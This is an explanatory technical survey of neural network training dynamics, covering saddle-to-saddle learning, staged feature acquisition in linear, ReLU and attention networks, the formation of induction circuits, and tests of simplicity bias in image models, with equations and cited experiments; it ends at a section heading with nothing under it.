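Suppose a network with one hidden neuron computes 3φ(2x) and has reached a fixed point, where the gradient is zero. Some error remains because one neuron is too few for the task. If we replace the neuron with two that both have input weight 2, and whose output weights are 1 and 2, the output and the errors stay the same because φ(2x) + 2φ(2x) = 3φ(2x).

The gradient also stays at zero. An output weight's gradient depends on the errors and on φ(2x), neither of which has changed. An input weight's gradient is also proportional to the neuron's output weight, so the two new input weights get one third and two thirds of the old gradient, which was zero. The argument works for any differentiable φ and any division of the 3, so a fixed point of the narrow network becomes a line of fixed points in the wider one.

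Unlike the narrow network, the wider one can move the two input weights apart. If this lowers the loss, the point is a saddle. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered such embedded fixed points in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues cite their work for the result that these points are saddles under mild conditions. In some cases they can be local minima instead.

There are other ways to embed a narrow network. If φ(0) = 0, we can add a neuron with all weights zero. In a ReLU network, the new neuron's input weights can be a positive multiple of an existing neuron's, and in a linear network they can be any combination of the existing ones. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, training visited saddles from these other embeddings. The plain split, though the easiest to check by hand, did not produce the plateaus.

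Invariant manifolds connect the embedded fixed points. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so gradient flow keeps them identical. A neuron with zero weights stays at zero if φ(0) = 0, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. As long as such a relation holds, a narrower network could compute the same function. A small perturbation that breaks exactly one relation gives the network one more effective unit, and gradient flow can then carry it to a fixed point with that many effective units.

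Zhang and colleagues prove the results about fixed points and invariant manifolds for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including in deep networks. These proofs show that suitable paths between saddles exist, but following them requires a carefully chosen push away from a saddle. Random initial weights are not chosen this way, so the explanation also needs an argument that training stays near these paths. Zhang and colleagues describe their arguments for this as heuristic.

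### Two reasons for learning in stages

In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, learning happens in stages because of the data. The estimate near the saddle at zero showed that the strongest mode grows fastest in all the hidden neurons at once. The stages have a different cause if each hidden neuron's activity is quadratic in its input weights, as with φ(z) = z².

For example, the equation dv/dt = v² has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t), so a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at t = 99. By then, a second unit that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.038. If both start a hundred times smaller, the second is at 0.0004 when the first reaches 1. With exponential growth, as in the linear case, the second unit would be at 0.8 for both pairs of starting values. Quadratic growth therefore turns a small initial difference into a large one, and the other units stay close to zero,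 which keeps the network near an invariant manifold with one effective unit.

Zhang and colleagues derive this separation for the leading terms of the full equations when the weights are near zero. If the initial weights are random with typical size ε, the other units' weights are still of order ε when one unit's weights reach order 1. The stages then come from differences in the initial weights, so which unit learns first depends partly on chance.

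The two causes lead to different predictions. Adding hidden units should hardly affect the plateaus of a linear network if it already has enough units for all the modes. In the quadratic case, more units mean smaller gaps between their starting values, which should shorten the plateaus. Giving all modes the same strength should remove every plateau after the first in a linear network, but only shorten them in the quadratic case. Both predictions held in simulations, with a simplified attention model as the quadratic example. Someone who sees plateaus in a small model can run the same two tests to find out what causes them.

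Some networks, such as those with tanh activations, fit neither description. A tanh network with small weights starts out nearly linear and first develops weights of rank 1. But tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), so neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional. The network then has no mechanism that leads it to a saddle with one effective unit, and Zhang and colleagues expect no saddle-to-saddle dynamics in tanh networks in general. When they changed the activation to z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, their simulation showed clear stages.

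ReLU networks have the necessary fixed points and invariant manifolds, and in simulations they gained kinks in stages. But neither derivation of the separation covers them, because ReLU is not a polynomial.

### Predicting which neuron activates next

With H hidden neurons, there are 2^H ways to choose which ones a network uses, and each choice can have its own saddles. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give an algorithm that predicts which saddles training will visit and when. It applies to two-layer networks with tiny initial weights and an activation that is zero at zero. At any moment, some neurons are active and the rest are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. All neurons start dormant, and the algorithm then goes as follows:

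1. Compute the residual, which is the part of the target output that the active neurons do not yet produce.
2. Let each dormant neuron change the direction of its weights to increase its utility, the average product of its output and the residual.
3. Add up each dormant neuron's utility over time, and activate the first neuron whose total reaches a threshold.
4. Train all the active neurons together until the gradient of the loss is zero. A neuron whose weights return to zero in the process becomes dormant again.
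5. Return to step 1, unless no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum.

Steps 2 and 3 describe a plateau, and step 4 describes a drop in the loss. We can treat them separately because small weights rotate much faster than they grow. If a neuron's output near zero is proportional to the κ-th power of the size of its weights, the direction of the weights changes at a rate proportional to size^(κ−2), and their size changes at a rate proportional to size^(κ−1). A dormant neuron's weights can therefore rotate to a useful direction while they are still too small to affect the residual.

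The threshold depends on the neuron's initial size. For κ = 2 it is the logarithm of 1/size, and for κ = 3 it is 1/size − 1. A neuron that starts at size 0.001 has to accumulate a utility of 6.9 when κ = 2 and 999 when κ = 3, so plateaus are much longer when κ is larger.

For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the same saddles and jump times as the complete result by Pesme and Flammarion. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, a version of the algorithm that activates directions instead of single neurons reduces to greedy low-rank learning. They conjecture a formula for the whole sequence in these networks, and their simulations support it. Nobody has proved in general that gradient flow follows the algorithm as the initial weights shrink to zero.

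### Fourier features in modular addition

The most detailed nonlinear prediction concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With p = 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier research on circuits found that networks trained on this task represent numbers by waves of several frequencies, called Fourier features, and add them by rotating around a circle. That research described the circuit in the finished network but did not explain when or why each frequency appears during training.

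Kunin and colleagues analyze a two-layer network with φ(z) = z². They represent each number by a shifted copy of a template, which is a list of p values. For the number 3, every value moves three places along, and values that pass the end wrap around to the start. The network receives the copies for a and b and must produce the copy for a + b. Any template is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, and a coefficient gives the size of each wave.

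They prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when all its weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient. The utility has no other local maxima, so neurons reach this maximum from almost every starting point. Six neurons with suitable phases (shifts of the waves) are enough to learn everything the template contains at that frequency. The utility of the remaining dormant neurons then has the same form, but without the learned frequency. Next, these neurons learn the frequency with the next largest coefficient, and so on.

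The test used p = 20 and a template of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network had 18 hidden neurons, or six for each frequency. According to the theory, learning a frequency lowers the loss by its squared coefficient divided by p. The loss should therefore start at about 6.56, level off near 1.56 and again near 0.31, and end at zero. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and its curves closely followed a numerical run of the algorithm from the same initial weights. The trained neurons formed groups by frequency, and their phases differed within each group.

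The theory also gives a lower bound on the waiting time, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient. Halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times larger if the dormant neurons start both waits at the same size.

This explains the order in which parts of a nonlinear circuit form, but for a more convenient task than the one in most earlier studies. Those studies usually gave the network one-hot inputs, in which a number is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the corresponding position. Such a template has equally large coefficients at every frequency except zero, so ranking them predicts no order. In this test, the network also trained on all 400 possible pairs of numbers, so the results don't show when a network begins to add unseen pairs correctly. Finally, the analysis of step 4 assumes that a whole group of neurons activates together, although the algorithm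 activates them one by one.

### When several circuits could do the same job

Several different circuits can often fit the same training data. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) show how differences in learning speed can determine which one a network learns. They study gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch parts of a linear network on or off depending on the input. Every route through the network is linear, but different inputs take different routes, so the network can compute nonlinear functions. A ReLU neuron is similar because it passes on a positive input unchanged and blocks a negative one.

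The gates are set in advance for every input, and training changes only the weights. The gates then affect learning only through the correlations in the data that each pathway receives. If these correlations share the same modes and the modes start decoupled, each mode follows its own equation, much as in an ordinary linear network. But the growth of a weight matrix is a sum over all the pathways that run through it, so a matrix that serves many tasks learns faster than one that serves few.

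Their main example has M input sources and M output destinations, and the network must apply the same mapping to every pair of a source and a destination. It could learn a private pathway for each pair or send all of them through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. Suppose P pairs share each hidden pathway, all pairs occur in training, and the inputs are whitened. Let a be the strength of a mode in the input and output matrices, and h its strength in the hidden matrix. Then

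τ da/dt = (√P/M²) h a (s − h a²)

τ dh/dt = (P/M²) a² (s − h a²)

With ten sources and ten destinations, P is 1 for a private pathway and 100 for a fully shared one. At equal weights, the shared pathway's hidden matrix grows 100 times as fast as a private pathway's, and its input and output matrices grow 10 times as fast.

If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one should remove most of the error before the private ones have grown much. Because the error drives the growth of every pathway, the private ones then stop growing. This is the "neural race". The equations describe networks with one fixed degree of sharing, and Saxe and colleagues use the learning speeds of these networks to infer what happens when several kinds of pathway compete.

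The result affects how the network handles pairs it has not seen. A private pathway for an untrained pair never learns, but a shared pathway already works if both the source and the destination have occurred in other pairs. In one simulation with seven sources and seven destinations, the network trained on only four destinations per source and handled the remaining pairs perfectly.

Sharing has less of an advantage when fewer pairs occur in training. In simulations with ten sources and ten destinations, shared pathways won reliably when each source was trained with at least about 40% of the destinations. Saxe and colleagues found a similar figure, again with gated linear networks, on tasks that combined many transformations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. But the figure varies, since 29% of the pairs were enough for stochastic gradient descent in the similar experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues.

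The race also depends on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained pairs equally well but failed on the untrained pairs, because the hidden layer kept a separate random representation for each source.

This theory links training dynamics to which circuit forms more directly than the others covered so far. The private pathways lose because they learn more slowly, although they would fit the training data just as well. But the theory takes the gates as given, whereas an ordinary network has to learn when each of its neurons should be active.

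Saxe and colleagues used XOR, the task of deciding whether two binary inputs differ, to test the connection to ordinary networks. A ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and small initial weights developed four types of neuron. Its loss closely followed the exact solution for a gated network with four pathways, each active on one of the four possible inputs. This shows that a gated network can describe a ReLU network's learning once one knows the right gates. However, XOR is a very small task, and the analysis does not derive the gates from the training process.

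### The first escape in deep networks

For deep nonlinear networks without predetermined gates, the available proofs mostly concern how training leaves the saddle at zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long this takes for smooth activations with a positive slope at zero, such as tanh. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the escape time grows in proportion to the following quantities:

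| Layers with small initial weights | Escape time grows as | Value for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 1 |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 100 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality. The delay in a ten-layer network with two small layers is therefore logarithmic, as in a two-layer linear network, although someone who saw only the loss curve might attribute the plateau to the network's depth.

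The proof starts from the balance between layers, which gradient flow preserves exactly in a linear network. With a smooth nonlinearity, the balance changes, but the change depends on zφ′(z) − φ(z), which is tiny near zero. The layers therefore stay almost balanced until the escape, and the problem reduces to the growth of a single signal.

The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector one gets by multiplying each input by its target output and averaging. One can compute Γ from the training data before training. Rawal and DeWeese tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They fitted each constant of proportionality on a single MNIST condition, then predicted the escape times for other targets, initial weights and images. The predictions were close, including with stochastic gradient descent.

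One of their results limits how far the idea of stages applies. If the network has a single output and the target combines several nonlinear features, all the features start to grow together as the network leaves the saddle, rather than one after another. This happens because the network is almost linear near zero, so it responds only to the single direction in which the inputs correlate with the target. The data and the target determine the proportions in which the features grow.

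Features can also cancel each other out. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features towards opposite directions, Γ fell and the network took longer to escape. In XOR, neither input alone correlates with the answer, so Γ is zero and the theory makes no prediction. The theory also doesn't cover how a network learns the separate features after the first escape.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so a deep ReLU network has no linear approximation there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) instead uses the fact that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Near zero, the weights therefore first settle on a direction and then grow along it. The paper studies the fastest of these escape directions.

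They prove that along this direction the deeper layers are close to rank 1. In layer ℓ, the ratio of the second singular value to the first is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4). This bound shrinks slowly with depth, halving only when ℓ is 16 times larger, and its constants are large. If the escape speed is half the maximum that the size of the data and the initial error allow, the bound doesn't fall below 1, the largest value the ratio can take, until about layer 450.

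The effect was much stronger in practice. In a six-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. This is what one would expect if the rank grows in steps, but the evidence comes from a single small network.

The early layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points on a circle, gave neighboring points opposite labels, and trained a network with three weight matrices. If all three matrices have rank 1, the highest escape speed is about 0.41. An escape direction with a rank-2 first matrix reaches 0.5, and wider networks escaped along it more often. The ranks of the individual matrices are therefore not a reliable count of learning stages.

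Bantzis and colleagues suggest bottleneck rank instead. It is the smallest k for which one can compute the network's function in two steps, passing only k numbers between them. They conjecture that bottleneck rank increases as a deep ReLU network moves from saddle to saddle.

No one has yet proved that deep nonlinear networks go through such a full sequence of saddles. For ReLU networks, a proof would have to show that training finds the fastest escape direction, at least when the network is wide enough. This may require an enormous number of neurons, because finding that direction is NP-hard even in shallow networks, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. The proof would also have to show that the low-rank layers keep their low rank until the next saddle, and that the same process repeats there.

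We also do not know which layers of a deep network gain effective units at each stage, or whether the list of embedded fixed points is complete. If the list were complete, a network at any plateau near a fixed point would be computing something a narrower network could compute. Without proof that it is complete, a plateau in a deep network's loss curve is a reason to examine its checkpoints but does not establish that the network is using few units.

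## Predicting when attention circuits form

An attention head has to learn which tokens to attend to, what to copy from them and how strongly to output it. Its output is a product of the weights that control these, so its training equations are nonlinear even without the softmax. The softmax is the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a few simplified cases, one can still analyze the equations well enough to predict when a head will form and what delays it.

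### Learning regression from the context

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a single attention layer trained to do linear regression. Each input sequence contains N examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x_q whose label the model must predict. All the labels in a sequence follow the same rule, y = w·x, but w is drawn anew for each sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples rather than memorize it.

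Without the softmax, and with a few unneeded weights set to zero, head i contributes

vᵢ cᵀUᵢ x_q

to the prediction. The vector c is the average of yₙxₙ over the context. The matrix Uᵢ comes from the head's key and query weights, and vᵢ is its value weight. For a long context, the best prediction is cᵀΛ⁻¹x_q, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This is ordinary least squares regression, and the heads together have to learn Λ⁻¹.

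Theorists often merge the key and query weights into a single trained matrix, Uᵢ. The model is then equivalent to a two-layer linear network that has one output and takes as inputs all the products of an entry of c and an entry of x_q. As noted earlier, a network with one output cannot go through a series of rank increases. Its only fixed points are the saddle at zero and the solutions. From small initial weights, the loss therefore stays flat for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1/(initial size), then drops once.

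Real transformers have separate key and query weights. In the simplest case, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and contributes v(c·k)(q·x_q). Near zero, each of the three factors grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. This is the quadratic growth described for nonlinear networks, in which one unit gets far ahead while the rest stay small. The leading head's key and query align with one of the main directions in which the inputs vary. If the variance along that direction is λ and the context is long, the value weight approximately follows

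τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³v⁵

From a small starting value v₀, the head takes about τ/(λ²v₀) to form. The model therefore learns directions with more variance first. From the same start, a direction with a quarter of the variance takes 16 times as long. As in linear networks, training from small weights visits fixed points for only D + 1 of the 2^D combinations of learned and unlearned directions.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested this with four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 examples per sequence. Their formula predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. With an unlimited context, each drop would equal the variance of the direction learned. In six runs started from different random weights, the loss leveled off at the predicted values, and later plateaus lasted longer.

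The theory also describes what the model computes on each plateau. After m drops in loss, the model performs principal component regression, projecting the query onto the m directions of largest variance and ignoring the rest. If the labels in a new sequence depend only on the direction with the third-largest variance, and the context is long, the model predicts about zero until the third drop and predicts well after it. The model's ability to learn from context therefore improves in steps, one head at a time.

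A head in a real transformer has many key-query pairs that share its value weights. With eight directions and one pair per head, the loss had eight plateaus. With two pairs per head it had four conspicuous plateaus, and with four pairs it had two. Once a head's value weight has grown, the gradients for its remaining pairs are larger, so those pairs learn with little or no delay. The number of plateaus so reflects the number of new heads, and counting plateaus would underestimate how many directions the model has learned.

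### How robust the staircase is

When Zhang, Singh and colleagues put the softmax back, the loss still dropped once with merged weights and several times with separate weights, although it fell slowly between drops instead of staying flat. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and the largest removed them. The optimizer also matters, since Dragutinović and colleagues find that all the heads of a linear attention model learn at the same time with the simplified version of Muon.

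Merging the keys and queries does not always change the training curve. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate weights in an appendix and finds similar training dynamics when there are fewer than D² training sequences. The separate weights eventually gave lower errors on new data.

Many recent theories keep the same simplifications. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still uses one layer with merged keys and queries and no softmax. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) separates keys and queries but starts from weights already aligned with the input directions, so training only changes the sizes of the weights.

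*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies a model closer to those used in practice. It trains a nearly standard transformer block, including the softmax, on artificial sequences in which particular earlier positions help to predict the next token. Attention starts out uniform. All the heads then begin attending to the same set of positions and compete for it, and the model learns further sets in later stages. The model still learns in stages, but it doesn't add one new head at each stage.

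### A reduced model of the induction head

An induction circuit needs two layers, which the regression model lacks. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) studies how this circuit forms in a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a three-layer classifier. The network receives eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item from the same class as at least one of them. It must choose the target's label from 32 possibilities.

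Accuracy on items from new classes, which the network can label only by using the context, first rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32. The two attention patterns of the induction circuit appeared only when accuracy jumped.

Reddy then replaced the circuit with a few numbers, an approach on which Muşat and colleagues later built. In the letters used earlier for their derivation, α is the strength of the first attention step, β that of the match and γ that of the output. With N items in the context and L possible labels, the loss is

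log[ 1 + (N − 1)e^(−γz) + (L − N)e^(−γz′) ]

where

z = (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = e^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = β e^α/(e^α + N)

The quantity z is how much more attention the correct label gets than another label in the context. The quantity z′ is how much more it gets than a label outside the context, which gets no attention.

When all three numbers are zero, only γ has a nonzero gradient, because outputting any label from the context is better than guessing among all 32. As in the derivation by Muşat and colleagues, β and α grow later, because each helps only once the later steps of the computation work. The gradient for β is proportional to γ and to e^α/(e^α + N), a factor that is only 1/9 at the start. The gradient for α is proportional to both γ and β.

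At first, γ therefore grows in proportion to time t, β to t² and α to t⁴. Each increase then enlarges the other gradients, and the exponentials accelerate growth further. In a numerical solution starting from zero with N = 8 and L = 32, the loss falls only from 3.5 to about 3.2 in the first 90 units of time, then drops below 1 in about another 12.

The two attention layers thus slow each other's learning, and both learn only after the output does. Reddy tested the second part of this explanation by removing the initial advantage of guessing among the context labels. If every possible label appears once in the context, then L = N, the last term in the loss vanishes, and γ has no gradient at the start either. Zero becomes a saddle, and the loss falls if β and γ both become positive or both become negative. Only the positive direction leads to the induction head. In a small network with the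 simplified circuit and a full classifier, two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four moved slowly towards a worse one. The full attention network also failed to learn the in-context solution reliably when L = N.

Before the jump, the target had already begun to attend to labels in general, which might have helped the circuit form. In another experiment, Reddy prevented this early attention in the reduced network. The jump still occurred, which ruled out the early attention as its explanation.

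The formula ignores random noise and replaces the varying number of competing tokens with a typical value. But other analyses also find that the weights that direct attention grow only once there is something useful to copy. In *Focus and Dilution*, the query and key weights stay tiny throughout the first stage because the leading term of their gradient is zero at the saddle. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), the key and query matrices also remain small while other weights grow, and only later develop a low-rank structure.

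### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

An experiment is needed to show that the parts of a circuit delay one another in a trained network, because a formula can only show that they might. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method they call clamping, in which they gave a network an ideal version of one part from the first training step and let it learn the rest.

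Their transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each, used the usual softmax, and was trained with the Adam optimizer. Each sequence contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, whose label the network had to predict. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels it had seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

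For the clamping experiments, they left only one head active in the second layer. The results were as follows:

| Supplied from the start | What the network still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the full run |
| The complete first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
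| Matching, including the first layer | Copying the label to the output | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first layer and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the first-layer step, the second-layer match and copying interact. The network learns each one fairly smoothly when the other two are in place, and the plateau appears when it has to learn at least two together. Researchers had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Copying corresponds to γ in Reddy's model, so the experiment supports including it.

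Clamping gives different information from the more common method of testing checkpoints. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, inserted a perfect matching pattern into each one and measured the loss. The loss still dropped suddenly, even though copying is learned smoothly on its own. During the ordinary run, the unfinished matching had weakened the gradient for copying, and inserting a perfect match afterwards cannot undo that effect.

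The method can itself slow learning. When the researchers copied first-layer weights from another trained network, the second layer learned more slowly than it did with weights from a network that had the same random start, because it had to find where the first layer stored information. They therefore fixed activations (the values the network computes) instead of weights. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token still slowed learning severely, probably because the clamp stopped some of them from helping with copying.

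The experiments also show a limit on predicting which head will form. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head at a time, each of the eight could solve the task, and the fastest was also the first to form in the full network. But the second head to form there was the third slowest on its own.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) keep the softmax and allow any number of layers, but they require each of a head's weight matrices to be diagonal and train only the attention weights.

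The transformer's output then depends on these weights only through products of pairs, one key weight with one query weight or one value weight with one output weight. Each pair (a, b) follows

da/dt = bg

db/dt = ag

where g measures how much a larger product would lower the loss. As in linear networks, a² − b² never changes, and small weights grow exponentially as long as g stays constant. The softmax and the other layers make g a complicated function of all the weights. But g hardly changes on a plateau, because the active weights have settled and the rest are too small to matter.

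If the initial weights have size ε, each stage in the theorem lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε). At the end of a stage, the rank of either the key-query product or the value-output product rises by at most one, in one head of one layer. The equations also imply that a head's value-output product must grow before its key-query product, because where a head attends makes no difference while it outputs nothing.

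The proof assumes that no two pairs become active at the same time, that the active weights settle at a strict minimum on each plateau, and that small disturbances do not change where they settle next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions on a single diagonal head that learned to imitate another. Steps were visible at ε = 0.01 and became clearer as ε shrank.

They then trained ordinary transformers with full weight matrices, default initial weights and trainable feed-forward layers. These were vision transformers trained on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. Because the initial weights already have high rank, the researchers tracked the stable rank of the change in each key-query and value-output product from its starting value. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values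 divided by the largest squared singular value.

In all these models, the stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, smaller initial weights lowered the final rank and made it easier to see new directions grow one after another. These results agree qualitatively with the theory, although the theorem does not cover Adam or the loss function used in these experiments.

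The measurements are weaker evidence that training has separate stages. Stable rank weights directions by their size instead of counting them, so a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of only 1.3. It can also rise smoothly while many directions grow together. The experiments therefore support the prediction that training adds directions gradually, but do not establish that a standard transformer moves from saddle to saddle.

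### What each result leaves out

None of these results predicts the training step at which a circuit will form in a large language model. They differ in what they omit and in how much of the prediction has survived in a more realistic network:

| Result | Simplified away | What survives in a more standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (Zhang, Singh and colleagues) | Softmax, further layers, feed-forward layers, natural text | Several drops in loss when one layer has softmax and separate keys and queries |
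| Three-number induction head (Reddy) | All other weights, noise, natural text | In a two-layer softmax network, guessing among context labels comes first, then both attention patterns together |
| Clamped circuits (Singh and colleagues) | Feed-forward layers, more than two layers, natural text | A plateau followed by a sudden drop, which also occurs in language models |
| Diagonal attention (Boix-Adserà and colleagues) | Full weight matrices, training of feed-forward layers, ordinary initial weights | Gradual rank growth in vision transformers and GPT-2 |

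The order in which parts form is likely to carry over to larger models better than the waiting times, because it depends on which parts are useless without others. The order could still change if a larger model has another way to do the same task. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward components.

### A missing component or a weak signal

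A circuit can form late because part of it is missing or because the data contain little evidence for it. The network with two weights a and b shows how to separate these causes. Let s be the strength of the signal, as in the exact solution, and let the product ab start at 0.000001. The table gives the time until the product reaches half of s, with τ = 1:

| Signal strength | Both weights have to grow | b has its final value from the start |
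|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| s = 0.1 | 58 | 6.9 |

Two of these cases take 6.9 units of time, but for different reasons. With s = 1 and both weights small, the loss plateaus and then drops. With s = 0.1 and b in place, the loss falls slowly but exponentially from the start. Supplying the missing weight removes the plateau in both rows, and the remaining time depends only on the signal. Smaller initial weights would lengthen only the times in the first column.

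Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to the induction circuit. Adding either image classes or labels delayed the sudden drop. To find out why, they clamped two of the three parts and trained the third. More classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse. When they supplied only the first layer, both changes caused a delay, so that test could not distinguish the two effects.

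The regression model allows a similar comparison between heads with one and two key-query pairs. With two pairs per head, the model learns the second direction after the first with little or no plateau, whereas with one pair it plateaus until a new head learns the second direction. The data are the same in both cases, so the plateau comes from the new head's missing value weight. The low variance of the later directions lengthens the plateau but would not flatten the loss by itself.

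Changing the training data is one way to test whether a weak signal is delaying an attention circuit. Reddy finds that in-context learning becomes stronger when each class in a sequence appears several times, and suggests that the extra demonstrations speed it up. A large vocabulary can slow the learning of attention. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyzes a one-layer model in which the early changes to the key-query weights are of order 1/N², where N is roughly the number of different tokens. Attention therefore stays almost uniform while the feed-forward layer learns a simpler association.

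Both causes can operate at once, as in the lower left cell of the table. Clamping may be hard to apply to a language model because it requires knowing the circuit and its ideal activations in advance, which is much easier for two labeled images than for ordinary text. A simpler intervention is weight tying, a common technique that uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Reddy suggests that this may give the model the output step from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary. If a tied model still formed its induction heads just as late, a missing output step would be an unlikely cause of the delay.

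## Testing the predicted order in image and language models

The theories described so far predict the order in which a network learns things better than they predict the timing. Tests on realistic networks therefore focus on order, usually by testing the claim that networks learn simple things first. That claim is hard to test unless researchers define "simple" in advance, because almost any order can be described as simple to complex after training.

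### Fixing the measure before the run

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that stochastic gradient descent first learns an essentially linear classifier and then makes it more complex. The paper leaves open which measure of complexity is right, and different measures can give opposite predictions. For example, a network might receive eleven inputs, each +1 or −1, and have to output the product of three of them. A measure based on description length predicts that the network will learn this rule early, because the rule is short. But no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the answer, so a measure based on simple correlations predicts late learning.

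The order also depends on what counts as learned. In a linear network with a single weight matrix, all modes reach half their final strength at the same time. But modes with final strengths of 4, 2 and 1 pass a fixed strength of 0.5 at 0.13τ, 0.29τ and 0.69τ, so using a fixed threshold makes simultaneous learning look sequential.

Checkpoints should be closest together early in training, where most of the predicted changes occur. The runs should also differ in their initial weights, since repeating a run with the same initial weights and a new order of examples tests much less. The total loss is a poor guide to what the network has learned. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and others in which the loss curve was smooth even though particular skills improved suddenly. The researchers could see these improvements only when they separated the loss by type of example.

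### From average images to higher-order statistics

Most tests on images rank statistics by how many pixels they involve. The mean of a class is its average image, and the covariance records how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels and carry information about edges and shapes. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) propose in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that classifiers learn to use these statistics in increasing order, a tendency they call a distributional simplicity bias.

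They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by building artificial copies of the training set. The crudest copy had the same mean and covariance as the real photographs in each class and was otherwise random. Two others came from image generators, the second more realistic than the first. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on each copy and measured its accuracy on real photographs. For about 50 steps, training on the crudest copy gave the same accuracy as training on real photographs. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the first generator's copy and about 2,000 for the second's.

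The same pattern appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. However, the three runs of each experiment shared their initial weights and differed only in the order and random alteration of the images. The copies are also ranked by the order of their statistics only up to the covariance, and by realism after that, because no distribution can have chosen statistics up to third order and none beyond. Two networks can also have equal accuracy while making different mistakes.

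Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks on real images and tested each checkpoint on altered ones, which shows more directly what a given network relies on. They used two kinds of test:

- **Grafting:** They changed the images of one class as little as possible while giving them the mean, or the mean and covariance, of another class. A network that relies on those statistics should assign the images to the other class.
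- **Deleting:** They generated images with the right low-order statistics for a class and as little other structure as possible. A network that relies only on those statistics should still classify them correctly.

After about 1,000 steps, a ConvNeXt V2 network classified over 40% of the images with a grafted mean and covariance as the new class. If grafting had no effect, networks would choose the new class much less than 10% of the time, because they would recognize the original one. In the deletion test, accuracy on images with only the right means peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also had the right covariances.

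Both effects later weakened, with accuracy often falling below 10%, so the loss on these images followed a U-shaped curve. The decline was small for handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate recognizable ones. Model size made little difference. Belrose and colleagues trained most of the networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and added one trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum to check that the optimizer was not causing these results.

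### Single words, pairs and longer sequences

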